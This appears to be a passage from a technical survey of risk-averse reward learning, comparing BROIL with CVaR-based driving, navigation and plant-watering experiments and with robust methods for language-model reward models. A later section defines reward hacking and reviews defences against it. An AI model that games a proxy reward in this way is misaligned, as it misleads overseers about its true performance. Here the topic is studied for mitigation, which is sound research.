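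Brown and Niekum's other grid tests show how the bound depends on the posterior. Over 200 random grids, the bound at α = 0.95 held 98 percent of the time, and on average it exceeded the true loss by 0.94 with one demonstration and by 0.13 with nine. An earlier theoretical guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. They also tested a demonstrator that acted at random 20 percent of the time. The bounds remained accurate when the confidence parameter β was above 1 and no more than 10. At β = 50 they often fell below the true loss because the inference treated mistakes as deliberate choices, an error that would also affect BROIL.

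Being able to ask a person questions can reduce an agent's need to hedge. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses value at risk to find the states where the agent most needs advice. The paper tests this in a three-lane driving simulator, using keyboard demonstrations of safe driving. With more demonstrations, the agent's queries shifted to rarer situations that the demonstrations had missed. The simulator had no true reward for scoring the result, so the experiment illustrates the method but does not measure safety.

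### Driving when the reward is known

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds, as closely as possible without a collision. The reward is known, and the uncertainty comes from the lead car, which picks a random action every 1.5 seconds. Each action has a 0.002 probability of being an emergency brake, so about 4 percent of episodes contain at least one. The objective is the average return over the worst 1 percent of episodes (α = 0.01 in their notation, which corresponds to α = 0.99 in BROIL).

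The method cut the tail cost by 28 percent compared with the baselines. The car kept a larger distance, used the gas and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that a risk-neutral car had. The standard policy gradient for CVaR did worse in the tail than risk-neutral training, even though it was designed to optimize the tail.

The standard method learns from only the worst four of the 400 episodes in each update, so it can overlook successful strategies, a problem called blindness to success. In a maze experiment, the long path is safer because a guard sometimes charges the agent for using the short one. The standard method took the long path in up to half its training episodes but never learned from them, because none was among the worst 5 percent. Greenberg and colleagues made two changes. They started with the average over all episodes and gradually narrowed it to the worst ones, and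 they sampled difficult conditions more often than they naturally occur, with weights to correct for this. Neither change worked alone in the maze. With only the gradual narrowing, the agent learned the short path, and with only the extra sampling, it still failed to learn from the long one.

The 28 percent does not estimate what BROIL would gain in driving, because if the reward were known for certain, BROIL would maximize the average return, just like the risk-neutral car that had the accidents.

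*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) deals with epistemic risk, though the reward is again known. The car earns reward for speed toward the next checkpoint on rough ground, but the return from actions it has rarely tried is uncertain. RACER trains several networks, each predicting a distribution of returns, and chooses actions by the CVaR of the combined distribution. It also limits the car's speed at first and raises the limit as the networks' predictions become more certain.

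Combining the networks' distributions before taking the CVaR penalizes disagreement between them. Suppose one network predicts a certain return of 10, and another predicts a 20 percent chance of a crash, with a return of 0, and an 80 percent chance of a return of 10. At α = 0.9, their separate CVaRs are 10 and 0, which average 5. The combined distribution has a 10 percent chance of a crash, so its CVaR is 0.

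Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on a real one-tenth-scale car and in two off-road simulations. The simulation figures are averages over five runs.

| Test | Method | Failures during training | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | Soft actor-critic | 4 | 2.92 |
| Real car | RACER | 2 | 3.32 |
| Flat simulation | Soft actor-critic | 287 | 5.87 |
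| Flat simulation | RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 |
| Flat simulation | RACER | 69 | 6.81 |
| Bumpy simulation | Soft actor-critic | 363 | 4.23 |
| Bumpy simulation | RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 165 | 4.60 |
| Bumpy simulation | RACER | 100 | 4.59 |

The real car had too few failures for a reliable comparison. In simulation, where the evidence is stronger, accounting for epistemic uncertainty cut failures by about 40 percent without making the car slower. Too much caution hurt performance, which dropped sharply once α reached 0.95.

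These results support using CVaR to act on disagreement between learned models, but RACER's uncertainty is easier to resolve than BROIL's. RACER's car observes its reward at every step, so it learns which actions are dangerous by driving, whereas a BROIL agent sees no rewards while it acts.

### One cautious reward for off-road navigation

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) tested robot navigation under uncertainty about the reward itself. A person steered a simulated ground vehicle through a part of a village with no mud, almost always on asphalt and occasionally on grass. The robot then had to plan routes where there was mud.

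Their method computes a posterior over 64 reward functions, in which grass, mud and asphalt each have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. It then reduces the posterior to one weight per terrain, using the lowest possible weight if the distribution of that terrain's weight is close to uniform and the mean otherwise. An ordinary route planner then uses these weights to choose a route.

The baseline was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Its weight for mud stayed at its initial value of zero because the demonstrations contained no mud, while its weight for grass was −0.304, so it preferred mud to grass. Ellis and colleagues ran each method five times on three routes and tested two priors, a nearly uniform one and one that encodes a preference between terrains. Each cell gives the share of the route in mud, then the path length.

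| Route | Maximum entropy | Uniform prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31%, 327 | 21%, 336 | 6%, 343 |
| 2 | 17%, 267 | 0%, 436 | 0%, 431 |
| 3 | 90%, 465 | 0%, 455 | 0%, 493 |

Avoiding mud made the second route more than 60 percent longer but added little to the first. On the third, the robot with the uniform prior avoided the mud and took a slightly shorter path than the baseline.

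However, these tests never used the method's pessimistic rule, which applies when a weight's normalized entropy (1 for a uniform distribution) reaches 0.99. The highest value for any terrain was 0.981, so the method set every weight to its posterior mean. The experiment therefore compares planning for the mean reward, which is BROIL at λ = 1, with a method that leaves the weight of unseen terrain at zero. It is good evidence for using a posterior, but it doesn't test whether planning more cautiously than the mean helps.

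The penalty for mud also came from the prior, because the demonstrations contained no information about it. The permitted weights average −0.5, and mud ended up at −0.687 with the uniform prior. If the threshold had been 0.95, that prior would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass to mud.

Ellis and colleagues cite traceability and reduced computation as advantages of fixing one reward before planning. The same weights also produce a cost map for any new area, whereas BROIL has to solve its optimization problem again when the map or starting point changes. But a reward fixed in advance can't account for different policies having different worst cases.

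Suppose a robot has to cross a field through one of two muddy patches or take a detour around both. One patch, equally likely to be either, hides a hole with a reward of −10, and the detour has a reward of −7. If the robot assigns each patch its lowest plausible reward, it assumes a hole in both and takes the detour, for a return of −7. Crossing each patch half the time has an expected return of −5 whichever patch has the hole. BROIL with the robust objective would choose this policy at every λ below 1, because none of its hypotheses has two holes. A fixed reward of −5 per patch would at least have kept the robot off the detour, but finding that value requires considering the hypotheses together.

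Under the baseline regret objective, using the lowest weight can also fail to capture the worst case. If a policy avoids grass that the demonstrator often crossed, the worst hypothesis for that policy is the one with the highest weight on grass.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) applied a similar pessimism to every cell of a grid. The planner samples reward functions from the posterior and gives each cell either the lowest of its sampled rewards or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. The lowest rewards in different cells can come from different reward functions, as with the two muddy patches. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the relative size of the variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards.

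In tests on 12-by-12 grids, the cautious planner had much lower returns than the risk-neutral one while the reward was still uncertain. In one example it preferred to stay near the start. Subtracting the variance once worked best of the four versions that Liampas tried. A simulated person, who knew the true reward, picked the reward function that led to the best behavior in each grid. The method found the true reward after 10 to 30 of these choices, depending on how it grouped the grids, and the cautious planner's shortfall then largely disappeared. Real people would probably need to make more choices, since it is hard to judge a reward function from its effects.

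### Training on the worst of several reward models

In k-of-N optimization, the agent repeatedly draws N reward models at random, finds the k under which its current policy does worst, and improves its average performance on those. Setting k equal to N gives ordinary risk-neutral training, and a small k with a large N makes the agent cautious.

The result is close to CVaR with a tail of size k/N, but with a softer edge. If a share p of all reward models are worse for the policy than a given model, that model's weight, relative to its original probability, is on average

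(N/k) · P(fewer than k of the other N − 1 draws are worse)

where each draw is worse with probability p. For 1-of-10 this is 10(1 − p)⁹, so the worst tenth of the models gets 65 percent of the weight, whereas CVaR at α = 0.9 would give it all of the weight. With 5-of-10, the weight falls smoothly from 2 for the worst model to 1 for the median and 0 for the best. About 12 percent of the total goes to the better half, which CVaR at α = 0.5 would ignore. A model's average weight doesn't jump when it enters or leaves the tail, which is one possible cause of PG-BROIL's instability at low λ.

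*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) applied the method to an agent that observes its reward only some of the time. A simulated robot waters plants in a room but observes rewards in only half of it. It gets 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a cactus. When all the cacti were in the unobserved half, a robot with a single reward model watered them about as often as the ordinary plants there. The model had learned to predict a reward for watering plants and extended this prediction to anything that resembled one.

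Their final experiment put ordinary plants and cacti in both halves and added unfamiliar plants to the unobserved half. They trained 500 reward models on the observed half, each from a different random start, and then trained policies with 5-of-10 and 1-of-10. With a single reward model, the robot watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode. Both cautious policies reduced this by about 80 percent while watering the ordinary plants 16 to 30 percent more often.

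The estimate of four waterings is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 8.0 over 30 runs. The difference between 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 was small, so moderate caution achieved most of the effect. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report how often the robot watered each plant, but not how much reward it earned from the unfamiliar ones. The results therefore show that the policies became cautious in the right places, but not that caution increased the return.

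The uncertainty is about the reward, as in BROIL. The reward models are neural networks that read the grid directly, without hand-picked features for each outcome, which is encouraging for a version of PG-BROIL with learned features. But the models learned from observed rewards instead of demonstrations, and their differences came from random starting weights. If 10 percent of such networks predict harm, the probability of harm isn't necessarily 10 percent, so the tail level is harder to interpret than with a posterior.

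### Planning against every reward that correlates with a proxy

Reward hacking means an agent scores well on a proxy reward while doing badly on the true objective. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, protect against it without using a posterior over rewards. They assume the true reward has correlation r with the proxy over the situations a trusted reference policy visits. The agent maximizes its return under the worst reward that meets this condition.

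The worst reward has a simple form. Scale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. An adversary makes this unknown part as low as possible wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy. The objective becomes

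maximize r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

where m is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy's occupancy departs from the reference's.

Suppose a policy has m = 1 and χ² = 2. If the assumed correlation is r = 0.9, its score is 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46, which beats the reference policy's score of 0. At r = 0.4 the score is 0.4 − 0.92 = −0.52, so the agent would do better to keep the reference policy. The score is a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference, in scaled units, as long as the assumed correlation is correct and the policy does nothing that the reference never does.

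The reference policy has the same role as the demonstrator in BROIL's baseline regret objective, because copying it always scores 0. But BROIL weighs each reward hypothesis by the evidence, while the max-min method guards equally against every reward with the assumed correlation, even one that demonstrations would have ruled out.

Liu and colleagues tested it on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering grid world, and a language model, with five random seeds per task. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy leaves out political cost, which has the same weight as infections in the true reward. The main baseline was occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. A second version of ORPO more thoroughly trained the network that estimates this departure.

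The max-min policies had better worst-case returns than both versions of ORPO and were competitive on the true reward. The first result is unsurprising, because these policies maximize worst-case return. The scoring excludes trajectories that leave the region covered by the reference policy, where the worst case is unbounded, although Liu and colleagues report how often policies leave it. Training the departure network better also made ORPO more robust, so part of the benefit comes from accurate estimation.

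A more informative test scored the finished policies on rewards that none of them had been trained on. For each of several correlations, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards for the traffic and pandemic tasks. The max-min policy had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

They also tried a version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as the BROIL experiments do. It had the best worst-case returns when the features were right. When the evaluation used features that were missing from training, its performance declined, while the general version's barely changed. The robot that has no feature for the power cable has the same problem. Unlike reweighting a posterior, penalizing any departure from the reference policy offers some protection against missing features.

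The correlation r is as hard to choose as λ. Liu and colleagues picked the value that gave the best worst-case return for each task, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. They didn't need the true reward to do this, whereas Javed and colleagues needed it to choose λ. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best r, and if r is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies.

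### Disagreement among reward models for language models

In the language-model task, the proxy reward came from a model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with an ensemble of reward models, a common defense against reward hacking. That policy's true return was only slightly higher than the reference policy's, and its worst-case return was lower than the max-min policy's. This is a single task, and the scoring again favored the max-min method because it used the objective that method optimizes.

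*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives such defenses a theoretical basis with a cautious reward, which subtracts a multiple of the variance when rewards are normally distributed. If the distribution comes from an ensemble, this penalizes an answer whenever the reward models score it differently. BROIL's CVaR instead depends on how much the policy's overall performance varies across the hypotheses.

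Suppose a language model gets two equally common prompts and has two equally credible reward models. It can give a bold or a bland answer to each prompt.

| Answer | Score from reward model 1 | Score from reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold answer to prompt A | 4 | 0 |
| Bold answer to prompt B | 0 | 4 |
| Bland answer to either prompt | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each bold answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting the standard deviation, or using the lower of the two scores, reduces each answer's value to 0, so the language model learns to give bland answers. But a policy that always gives bold answers averages 2 under both reward models, so its CVaR is also 2 and BROIL would choose the bold answers at any λ.

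If reward model 1 instead gave both bold answers a 4 and reward model 2 gave both a 0, the penalty on each answer would stay the same, but the policy's CVaR at α = 0.5 would drop to 0. BROIL would then choose the bland answers at any λ below 0.75.

Which measure is better depends on who bears the losses. A robot that works for one owner can reasonably offset a loss on one task against a gain on another. A language model's prompts come from different people, and someone who gets a worthless answer doesn't benefit from a stranger's good one. Penalizing each answer separately protects that person better, but it also produces more bland answers.

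Neither measure detects an error that all the reward models share, such as overrating confident but false answers. Liu and colleagues suggest using methods such as ensembles to build a better proxy for max-min training. The penalty for departing from the reference policy would still apply where all the reward models agree.
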